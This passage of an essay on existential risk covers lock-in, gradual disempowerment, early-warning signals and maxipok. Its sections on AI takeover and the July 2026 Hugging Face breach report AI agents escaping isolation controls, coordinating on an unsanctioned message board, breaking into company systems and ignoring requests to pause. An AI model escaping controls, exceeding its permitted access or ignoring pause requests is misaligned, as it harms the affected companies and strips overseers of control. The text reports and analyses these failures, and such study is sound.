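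MacAskill has better evidence that people would try to make their values permanent. He lists rulers who purged rival beliefs, from Pope Innocent III, whose crusade in southern France helped wipe out the Cathars, to Stalin and Pol Pot. But the same list shows that such efforts often fail. Mary I burned Protestants, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. MacAskill also offers a milder candidate for a lasting value. The founders of the United States wrote liberal principles into a constitution that has kept much of its influence for over two centuries. If AI systems came to enforce those principles throughout the world, the founders would have shaped the very distant future.

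Lock-in can be benign. People might want to make basic rights or democratic voting permanent, and Finnveden and colleagues observe that some stability may be needed to prevent a later tyranny. They favour institutions that resist every change except those that people have endorsed, such as the results of elections or moral reflection. Under Bostrom's definition, such an institution would protect humanity's potential as long as it allowed those changes in practice.

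### If the AI itself takes power

A human dictator would need loyal AI, and a disloyal system might take the dictator's place. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who used AI to seize a country would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize it for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it. An attempt to set up a human dictatorship might therefore lead to an AI takeover.

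Finnveden and colleagues deliberately leave open whether institutions would be stable after an AI takeover, but a takeover might be irreversible for humanity even if all the remedies against drift failed. A human tyranny is not permanent if its rulers fall or soften while people who could benefit are still alive. If an AI killed everyone, later changes in its goals would not bring humanity back. If it left people alive but powerless, its goals could change a great deal without ever leading it to return control to them.

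Whether an AI takeover would also destroy the value of the future is a separate judgement. MacAskill points out that an AI that had displaced humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Calling the takeover an existential catastrophe implies that this civilisation would be much worse than the one people would have built. He suspects that most readers would agree, but the claim needs its own argument. It is easy to accept if the AI cared only about some trivial goal. People would disagree more about an AI civilisation full of conscious and happy minds, much as they do about the fate of Torres's uploaded extremist.

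### The breach of Hugging Face

Present AI systems are far from ruling anything, but in July 2026 some escaped their developers' limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet while the company was testing them on computer-security tasks. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

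OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to cheating. The agents were looking for solutions to very hard or impossible tasks, and many kept going for days after finding the answer because they believed a further check would reject it. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. Nothing in this account suggests a plan to hold power or stop people from shutting the agents down.

OpenAI's control of the agents failed for weeks. One team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July cleared the board without realising its significance, and the agents soon built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the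 next day its staff connected the agents' activity to the attack. They stopped the test runs and quarantined the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

People found the agents, stopped them and could change how they trained the next ones, so the incident should not be called a state of no return. In the landscape of valleys and ridges, the agents had pushed the world a little way and it came back. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", a fair description of a failure that leaves time to respond. The episode is evidence about how a loss of control might begin, but there is very little in it to show how long one could last.

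The agents' behaviour does bear on the stability of goals. OpenAI found that they adopted goals from one another, and that some dropped their own tasks to gather whatever might help the group. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A dictator could not have built a lasting regime with agents like these. Their influence on one another also weakens the case for letting many copies vote, since their mistakes would not be independent. Better training may well reduce such behaviour, so future systems would not necessarily drift in the same way.

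Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on the company's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for the research organisation METR and the third for Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May. OpenAI (2026) says in its longer technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If true, this is reassuring about those products, but the company had chosen to run these tests with weaker safeguards.

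### Evidence that would bear on permanence

Nobody could show by observation alone that a regime would last a million years. If nothing fails in n independent trials, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a regime's chance of ending was below 7 in 100,000 per century would therefore take about 43,000 century-long trials without a failure. With AI systems, researchers can partly replace such trials by running many copies through simulated years and checking whether their goals change. But these tests can cover only situations that the testers can create, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that some situations an AI would meet over a long period may be too expensive or difficult to simulate.

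Shorter experiments could still change the estimate. The most useful ones would measure whether an AI system's goals drift more as it learns more, and whether copies with different experiences drift in the same direction. If the drift levelled off and resets reliably reversed it, there would be a stronger case that a regime could last. If the drift kept growing, or spread from AI systems to the systems supervising them, a regime would have to choose between adapting to the world and keeping its goals.

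An assessor should also look for political and military evidence, including how much military and police work still requires people who could refuse an order, and who can change the instructions of the AI systems that do the rest. A country where several independent bodies must approve such a change would be harder to capture than one where a single office controls all the systems. The assessor should also find out whether small states can still defend themselves against large ones and whether people can still leave. This evidence would not establish that a regime could last for a million years, but it could show that one of the usual ways regimes end or people escape them was disappearing.

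## Recognising gradual change that cannot be reversed

A bad situation could also become permanent without anyone trying to make it so. No coup, war or laboratory accident would mark the date of the catastrophe, and people might learn only long afterwards that they could no longer reverse it. Bostrom's first examples were the "whimpers" he described in 2002. He thought that one of them, the erosion of human values by competition, should weigh heavily in long-term planning even though it might take a very long time.

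### How competition could remove what people value

Bostrom developed this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Evolution favours whatever reproduces most successfully, which may not be the higher and more worthwhile forms of life that people often expect. Humour, music and play presumably survived because they helped our ancestors, for example by impressing mates and allies, but they might be a waste of time in an economy of uploaded or artificial minds. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised software until nobody is left who experiences anything. In another, the most successful minds do nothing except monotonous work.

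An invented example gives a sense of the pace. One group spends part of its income on things it enjoys, and its wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. A second group reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent. If the first group starts with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, its share after t years is

99 / (99 + e^(0.01t))

The first group still holds 90 per cent of the world's wealth after 240 years and half after 460, but only 1 per cent after 920. By year 460, its members are nearly 10,000 times as rich as their ancestors were at the start, so they have little reason to complain, even though they are about to permanently lose their majority share.

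Bostrom's remedy was to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing the second kind of group. In this example, a tax that lowered its growth by one percentage point would be enough. But the tax would have to apply everywhere, because a country that imposed it alone would fall behind. Bostrom thought that applying it everywhere might require a singleton, which the first group could create while it held most of the world's wealth and power, but perhaps not afterwards. This is why he had written in 2002 that the only feasible way to avoid such an outcome may be to prevent the chain of events from starting.

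His second example was Robin Hanson's scenario of a race to colonise space. Selection would favour colonists who put everything they had into sending out more probes, and they might use up the resources of the accessible universe in the process. Such a race would be especially hard to call off, because if the probes travelled at close to the speed of light, news of a later change of policy could barely catch up with them.

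The spread of farming is a partial precedent. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed many more of them. Once populations had grown, most people could not have gone back, because hunting and gathering would have fed only a small fraction of them. Competition had produced a change that was practically irreversible and bad for many who lived through it. It was not an existential catastrophe, because farming also led to cities, science and much longer lives. Anyone who argues that a gradual change will be existential therefore has to show that the new state is a dead end as well as hard to leave.

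### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state, without assuming that AI systems seek power or deceive anyone. They argue that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people in order to function. They think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

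| What institutions need from people | What people gain from it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Wages to spend and the power to strike | Firms use AI systems that are cheaper and easier to copy |
| Taxes | Governments invest in education and extend political rights | Governments live on revenue from AI companies |
| Consent and cooperation | Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and rulers fear unrest | AI takes over policing, surveillance and administration |
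| Participation in culture | Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them on to one another |

The change begins with labour. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so people now account for most of both supply and demand. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. People who expect a machine to take over a job have less reason to spend years training for it, and once they stop training, the machine becomes harder to replace.

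As people lose wages, the state collects less tax from them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI revenue to a "rentier state", which depends more on income such as oil money than on its citizens' taxes and so can ignore them. The comparison supports the claim that a state becomes less responsive when it needs its citizens less, but it doesn't show that this change is permanent. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have leverage may survive its loss, at least for some decades.

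Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. If people lost their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence government policy and public opinion, and so grow richer still.

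In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people stay comfortable or become richer while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards ends that no person chose. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, depending on how much value those ends would produce and whether people could ever take back control.

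Visible harm may be a poor guide to how far a gradual change has gone. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simplified model, inspired by simulations that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. In the model, wages rise at first as AI automates part of the work, then collapse before AI has automated all of it. Workers' pay would be rising during the years when they could most easily have bargained for a lasting share of control. The model is only an illustration, and real wages might instead fall early, which would at least give people a warning.

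### Small harms that end in collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two causal routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Ord described a true existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Bostrom's definition allows for both routes because it includes processes as well as events.

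Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalised propaganda have polluted public debate, and surveillance has destroyed much of the trust in government. None of this is fatal by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people stop believing official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

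In this scenario the harm is visible for years, but people miss how fragile they have become. In gradual disempowerment there may never be a collapse, and the economy may run better than before. The two are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control", which it defines by a build-up of disruptions and then models as a loss of jobs that leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. The distinction matters because spare generators and independent power grids would help against Kasirzadeh's collapse but would not preserve workers' leverage.

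Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not explain why survivors could not rebuild. Her scenario describes a plausible global catastrophe. It would be existential only if survivors also faced one of the obstacles to recovery discussed earlier, such as a lack of fuel for a second industrialisation.

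### Opinions that come back as evidence

Culture offers the best opportunity so far to test the idea of gradual lock-in with data. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of AI helping to spread a cultural pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually train their public models to prevent this, so people could correct the pattern once they noticed it.

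Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a less conspicuous loop. A language model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users take the answers as independent support for what they already thought. The model then learns these more confident opinions in turn. Qiu and colleagues put the loop into a mathematical model with one AI and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

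(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, recycled opinion eventually outweighs direct evidence if both weights are above 0.1. The users keep making fresh observations, but these accumulate at a steady rate, while recycled opinion grows exponentially. If both weights are 0.11, it grows by about 10 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, recycled opinion has increased roughly 14,000-fold and direct evidence only 100-fold, so chance errors from the first few rounds decide the result.

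The result assumes that trust remains high. If users became suspicious and their trust fell permanently below the threshold, the same equations imply that the recycled opinions would fade and the evidence would eventually determine what users believe. The model therefore describes a strong attractor that users could escape by losing trust. Anyone calling the false belief permanent would also have to explain why people would never become suspicious.

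Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether a falling population would be good for future generations. On all four, opinions started out divided and converged near one end of the scale. But the authority knew only what the simulated people believed, and nobody received new evidence, so some kind of agreement was likely from the start. The drift towards extreme views is more interesting, though a language model playing a person may be easier to sway than a real person.

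Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over roughly a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were, concentrating on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it turned downwards at all three dates for which they had data.

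Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to see whether the same people's messages had become less varied or different people had arrived. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the changes happened. Messages are also an imperfect guide to beliefs, since someone can ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics without changing their mind about any of them. A year of data could not show that a loss of variety was irreversible. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

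### Signs that a threshold is near

If a gradual change has a threshold, researchers might be able to detect it before the system reaches it, from how the system responds to small shocks. In the landscape with two valleys, the right-hand valley becomes flatter as the ground tilts, so the ball takes longer to return after a nudge. Scientists call this critical slowing down. In the equation given earlier, dx/dt = x − x³ + h, a small displacement from the ball's resting place x* shrinks at the rate 3x*² − 1, which falls to zero at the threshold.

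| Tilt (h) | Share of the way to the threshold | Time for a small displacement to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent | 0.35 |
| −0.30 | 78 per cent | 0.81 |
| −0.38 | 99 per cent | 3.7 |

When a system is more than three-quarters of the way to the threshold, it takes only a little over twice as long to recover from a disturbance as it did at the start. Most of the slowing comes at the end, when there may be no time left to stop the change. Researchers who cannot disturb a system themselves look at its natural fluctuations instead. As recovery slows, each measurement becomes more like the one before it, and the fluctuations become wider.

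Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to a lake in Wisconsin and found warning signs more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found that the climate's fluctuations slowed before eight abrupt changes in the ancient past. But Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen found no such warning before the sudden warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random shocks had probably pushed the climate out of a state that was still stable.

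False alarms are just as much of a problem. Fluctuations can widen because the shocks have become larger or the measuring instruments have changed. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of systems approaching a threshold and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If one system in 20 is approaching a threshold, only about 17 per cent of the alarms will be correct.

There is some evidence of early-warning signals in human societies, all of it from the distant past. Sean Downey and colleagues reported warning signals before population collapses among Europe's first farmers, and Marten Scheffer and colleagues reported slowing before upheavals in the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Both groups studied small farming societies and already knew when the collapses had happened. Predicting a collapse in a modern state would be much harder. Kasirzadeh lists how to identify early-warning signals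 for AI risk as an open question.

Some gradual losses would give no signal of this kind, even in principle. In the example of the two groups with different growth rates, the first group's share declines smoothly from the first day. No valley ever held that share in place, so no valley can flatten. An assessor who found no slowing down could not conclude that the change was harmless.

### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

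The most serious objection to all these scenarios is that people would resist if their position kept getting worse for decades. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would counteract it. He expects AI to divide society into those who depend on it for their living and those who lose by it, and the losers to organise. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled, and may be better placed to resist than the textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812.

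Jedlička also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. Compared with the United States, the European Union protects workers more strongly, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Disempowerment is permanent for humanity only if no country avoids it, or if those that do cannot help the rest.

These are good reasons to expect a more turbulent path than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but weaker reasons to expect a good ending. As Jedlička himself says, the direct effects of the machine-breakers' revolts were often short-lived. Industrial workers did better later, when they won the vote and formed unions, but they had leverage because factories still needed their labour and armies still needed their sons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove this kind of leverage. They also predict that countries that limited AI would become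 poorer and weaker than the rest, so such a country might survive without much influence. Serious conflict over AI could even speed up the change if frightened governments automated their police.

The disagreement is therefore about whether harm becomes visible before people lose the means to respond. In the example of the two groups, the wealthier group has 220 years between falling to 90 per cent and losing its majority, which is ample time if it is watching its share and not just its income. If AI brought the same shift within 20 years, while wages rose for the first 15, most people might not object until they could no longer influence the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

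### What an assessor could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each part of society. For the economy, they would track labour's share of income, AI's share, counted separately, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed material is still made by people, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. Their political measures include AI's role in courts, lawmaking and the security forces, and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes.

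The measures differ in how early they would give a warning. Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a lasting fall would be hard to dismiss, but it might come after people had already lost much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the length and complexity of laws, but these can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The share of major decisions that AI systems make is a more direct measure of human control, although it may be hard to tell a manager who uses an AI's advice from one who approves whatever it proposes.

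The most direct way to test whether people could still reverse the change would be to try reversing it on a small scale. A tax office or hospital could switch off its AI systems for a week and record how much of its work the staff could still do. Researchers could repeat the test every year to see whether recovery took longer each time. They could also record how long it takes to overturn a wrong automated decision about someone's benefits, and how often governments change course after losing an election or a court case over AI. Nobody knows what level of any of these measures would mark a point of no return. But an office that could work without AI last year and cannot now has become less able to reverse the change, and its managers can discover this while people who remember the old methods are still there to teach others.

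## Choosing what to do when a mistake cannot be corrected

A tax office that switches off its AI systems for a week can switch them on again, so the experiment does little harm even if it goes badly. People settle most questions about new technology by trying something, seeing what breaks and repairing it. This approach cannot work for existential risks, as Bostrom argued in 2002, and the precautions that people must take instead may require moral as well as economic sacrifices.

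Bostrom also doubted that existing attitudes and institutions would help much. They developed through experience of smaller disasters, and since nobody has seen humanity destroyed, people's fear of it may have little to do with the size of the danger. Markets and national governments also tend to spend too little on protection, because safety from an existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people receives a benefit of 5, so it has no selfish reason to pay for the precaution alone.

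People can still learn from smaller mistakes. Bostrom pointed out that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, although most serious existential risks have no such precedent. The Castle Bravo test was a survivable mistake that taught physicists about lithium. The most important factor in a decision is how much people can find out before they take a step they can't reverse.

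### Maxipok

Maxipok is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. It is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. Maximin gives no reason to reduce existential risk. Some chance of extinction remains whatever people do, so extinction is the worst case for every action, and these worst cases differ only in how pleasant life would be before the end. Bostrom remarked that under maximin everyone ought to start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok takes account of probabilities, so cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent counts as an improvement even though the worst case is the same.

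The arithmetic behind the rule uses Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^−8, and

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

So reducing existential risk by this tiny amount would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. If space settlement is possible, the reduction would be worth far more.

The calculation gives the value of success, but it isn't evidence that any particular project will succeed. Nobody can measure a change of one in 100 million in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Supporters of a research programme may believe it lowers the risk by that much, but it might raise the risk by the same amount, for example by spreading a dangerous idea. The same calculation would then count the programme as a loss of 100 million lives. The calculation is much more useful for comparing actions whose effects on the risk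 are large enough that people can give reasons for their estimates.

### Delay against safety

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that stars are burning their fuel without supporting any life, a loss he called "astronomical waste". He calculated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than 10 trillion lives, even if only 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star. A utilitarian might conclude from this that nothing matters more than developing technology quickly.

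Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the value those galaxies could provide, whereas a catastrophe would lose all of it. If the resources would remain usable for a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 per cent of that time. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his advice to utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

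Bostrom noted an exception for anyone who cares only about people who exist now or who will exist in any case. Someone with that view has to weigh safety against speed, without giving either automatic priority, because those who die of old age during the delay gain nothing from what comes after it.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more general account of why irreversible decisions call for delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Building there destroys the wilderness permanently, while preserving it leaves open the option to build later. If new information about the area's value is on the way, preserving the area has an extra benefit, because the decision can still be changed when the information arrives. Economists call this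 benefit quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result.

Suppose a new technology yields 100 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise causes an irreversible loss of 1,000. The expected value of deploying it now is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

Waiting costs 5 and reveals which case holds. The developers then deploy the technology if it is safe and abandon it if it isn't, so the expected value of waiting is

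0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85

Changing one assumption at a time shows where this advantage comes from.

| Assumptions | Deploy now | Wait, then make the best choice | Never deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is irreversible and waiting reveals the truth | −10 | 85 | 0 |
| Somebody can undo the harm for 20, and waiting reveals the truth | 88 | 85 | 0 |
| The loss is irreversible and waiting reveals nothing | −10 | −5 | 0 |
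| The loss is irreversible and waiting reveals half of the dangerous cases | −10 | 35 | 0 |

If somebody can easily undo the harm, deployment is the best test, and waiting only postpones the benefits. If the loss is irreversible but the developers would learn nothing by waiting, delay makes them lose 5 and leaves them with the same bad bet. They should then refuse the technology altogether, which shows that irreversible harm can be a reason against acting even when there is no reason to wait.

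In the original case, the quasi-option value is 90, because the choice is worth 90 once the truth is known and 0 without new information. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile at any cost below 90. The information doesn't have to be perfect. A test that never raises a false alarm is worth its cost of 5 if it catches more than 15 per cent of the dangerous cases.

All this assumes that nobody else deploys the technology in the meantime. Suppose a rival might do so, with the same consequences for the world. If the chance of this happening during the wait is z, waiting is worth 85 − 100z, which is better than deploying now unless z is above 95 per cent. A race is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than it seems, at least for someone who counts losses to the world and not just the profit from being first, though it is a strong reason to seek an agreement with the rival.

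Bostrom's argument for keeping humanity able to revise its ideals has the same structure, except that the missing information is about morality. Being able to change course has option value, which humanity would lose by permanently committing to the utopia it prefers today.

### Whether a saved future would last

The figure of 10^16 lives assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will go on to live out its billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines what happens if each century is as dangerous as this one. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value after that. The expected value of the future is then

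v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything expected afterwards. The gain is therefore

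f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds ten percentage points to the chance of getting a further five centuries, and halving a risk of 2 per cent adds one point to the chance of getting a further 50 centuries. Each gain is worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, however long humanity might in principle survive.

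This greatly reduces Bostrom's figure. A constant population of a billion makes a billion lives per century. If the risk in every century is 0.1 per cent, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10,000 lives instead of Bostrom's 100 million. If the risk is 20 per cent, it is worth 50 lives. Someone who thinks all centuries are very dangerous therefore has less reason to reduce the risk by each percentage point. The same assumption weakens Parfit's comparison, since the survivors of his lesser war would probably not have a billion years either.

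Thorstad tries several ways to restore the enormous value of reducing existential risk. Future centuries may be better or more populous than ours, so he lets value grow. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth 100 times as much as the first, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in this century is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half times the present century, or nearly 50,000 times if the risk is only 0.2 per cent. Faster growth therefore adds far more value when the risk is low than when it is high. Without growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in all future centuries at once is worth five-ninths of a century.

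A fall in the risk itself does help. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one, if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the perils end.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
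|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

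In 2009 Bostrom gave reasons to think that the dangerous period might be short. A civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence could use its foresight to avoid later disasters. Self-sustaining settlements around many stars would be harder to destroy than a single planet. Once people have made most of the possible revolutionary inventions, any that were going to cause a catastrophe would probably have done so. In attractor terms, he was suggesting that technological maturity has a very low escape rate.

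These reasons are not equally strong. Distance protects settlements from an asteroid or an epidemic, but less well from a hostile superintelligence that can also travel. The end of invention would prevent new dangers but would not remove existing ones. Bostrom also later accepted that destruction might remain easier than defence at technological maturity. Superintelligent planning could protect against nearly everything if the planner had good aims. Thorstad sets this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper, so he does not test the reason Bostrom's case most depends on.

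Thorstad concentrates on the hope that humanity will become wiser or richer. Ord expects it to acquire civilisational virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that even perfect unity would have a limited effect. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people would value safety at most 20 times as much if it came to care equally about everyone in the world, and the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of 20 to produce astronomical values.

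The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that rich societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he notes that the dangers people fear most come from new technology, not consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, which they are unlikely to do when safety is a global public good.

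The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad by citing the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead thought it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years, given how little anyone knows. This uncertainty greatly affects the result. Someone who gives only a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table should value the action at 1.6 centuries for that reason alone, 16 times its value under constant risk. If the risk after the perils were 1 in 10 million per century, low enough for humanity to have a fair chance of lasting a billion years, the same 1 per cent chance would make the action worth about 1,600 centuries.

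Thorstad's result doesn't refute maxipok, but it shows that the 10^16 calculation omits a premise. Reducing today's risk has astronomical value only if humanity has some prospect of soon reaching a safe state that it would hardly ever leave. Even without that premise, an extinction risk is worth reducing to save the people it would kill and preserve the century or so that follows.

### Futures that are neither good nor lost

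Maxipok also ignores how good an outcome is, as long as it avoids catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi object to this with the example of a strong world government. In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent by making people less free and less diverse. If the future without that loss is worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. A person who followed maxipok strictly would still choose the government, because it maximises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

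They separate the two effects of any action. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the total change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5, which add up to a net loss of 4. Maxipok is a good substitute for the whole sum only when the second part is small.

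That would be so if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless and no action could produce anything in between. Bostrom had written in a reply to Beckstead that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely outcomes divide sharply like this, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi consider several arguments that outcomes do divide this way. One is that decent civilisations converge on the best course. Another is that value has an upper limit. A peaceful solar system of a hundred billion free and happy people seems so good that few would risk it for anything better. If it is already close to the limit, almost any civilisation that survives in good condition would achieve nearly all the value possible. But suffering does not seem to have a comparable limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously from one another.

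A rival argument is that the best use of matter and energy might produce thousands of times more value than ordinary good uses, so only a civilisation devoted to it would achieve much of the possible value. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. Even if the argument is right, they point out, different groups might share out the stars and only some of them might pursue what is best. The future could then have any value between nothing and the maximum, depending on how much each group gets.

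One commenter on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, defended maxipok by arguing that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins are existential catastrophes by definition, so the rule already covers them. The commenter accepted an exception for a universe divided equally between a good civilisation and a poor one. This defence may be enough for choosing broad priorities, but it does not help with the world government, where the loss is 5 per cent and people must decide whether the extra safety is worth it.

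MacAskill and Assadi propose looking for any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This is hard to apply because nobody can confidently estimate a 5 per cent loss across all future time, whereas people can often agree that extinction or a brutal permanent tyranny would be terrible. Maxipok is easier to apply because it ignores finer differences, but it becomes dangerous when a precaution would itself make a lasting change to society.

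### When caution cannot be undone

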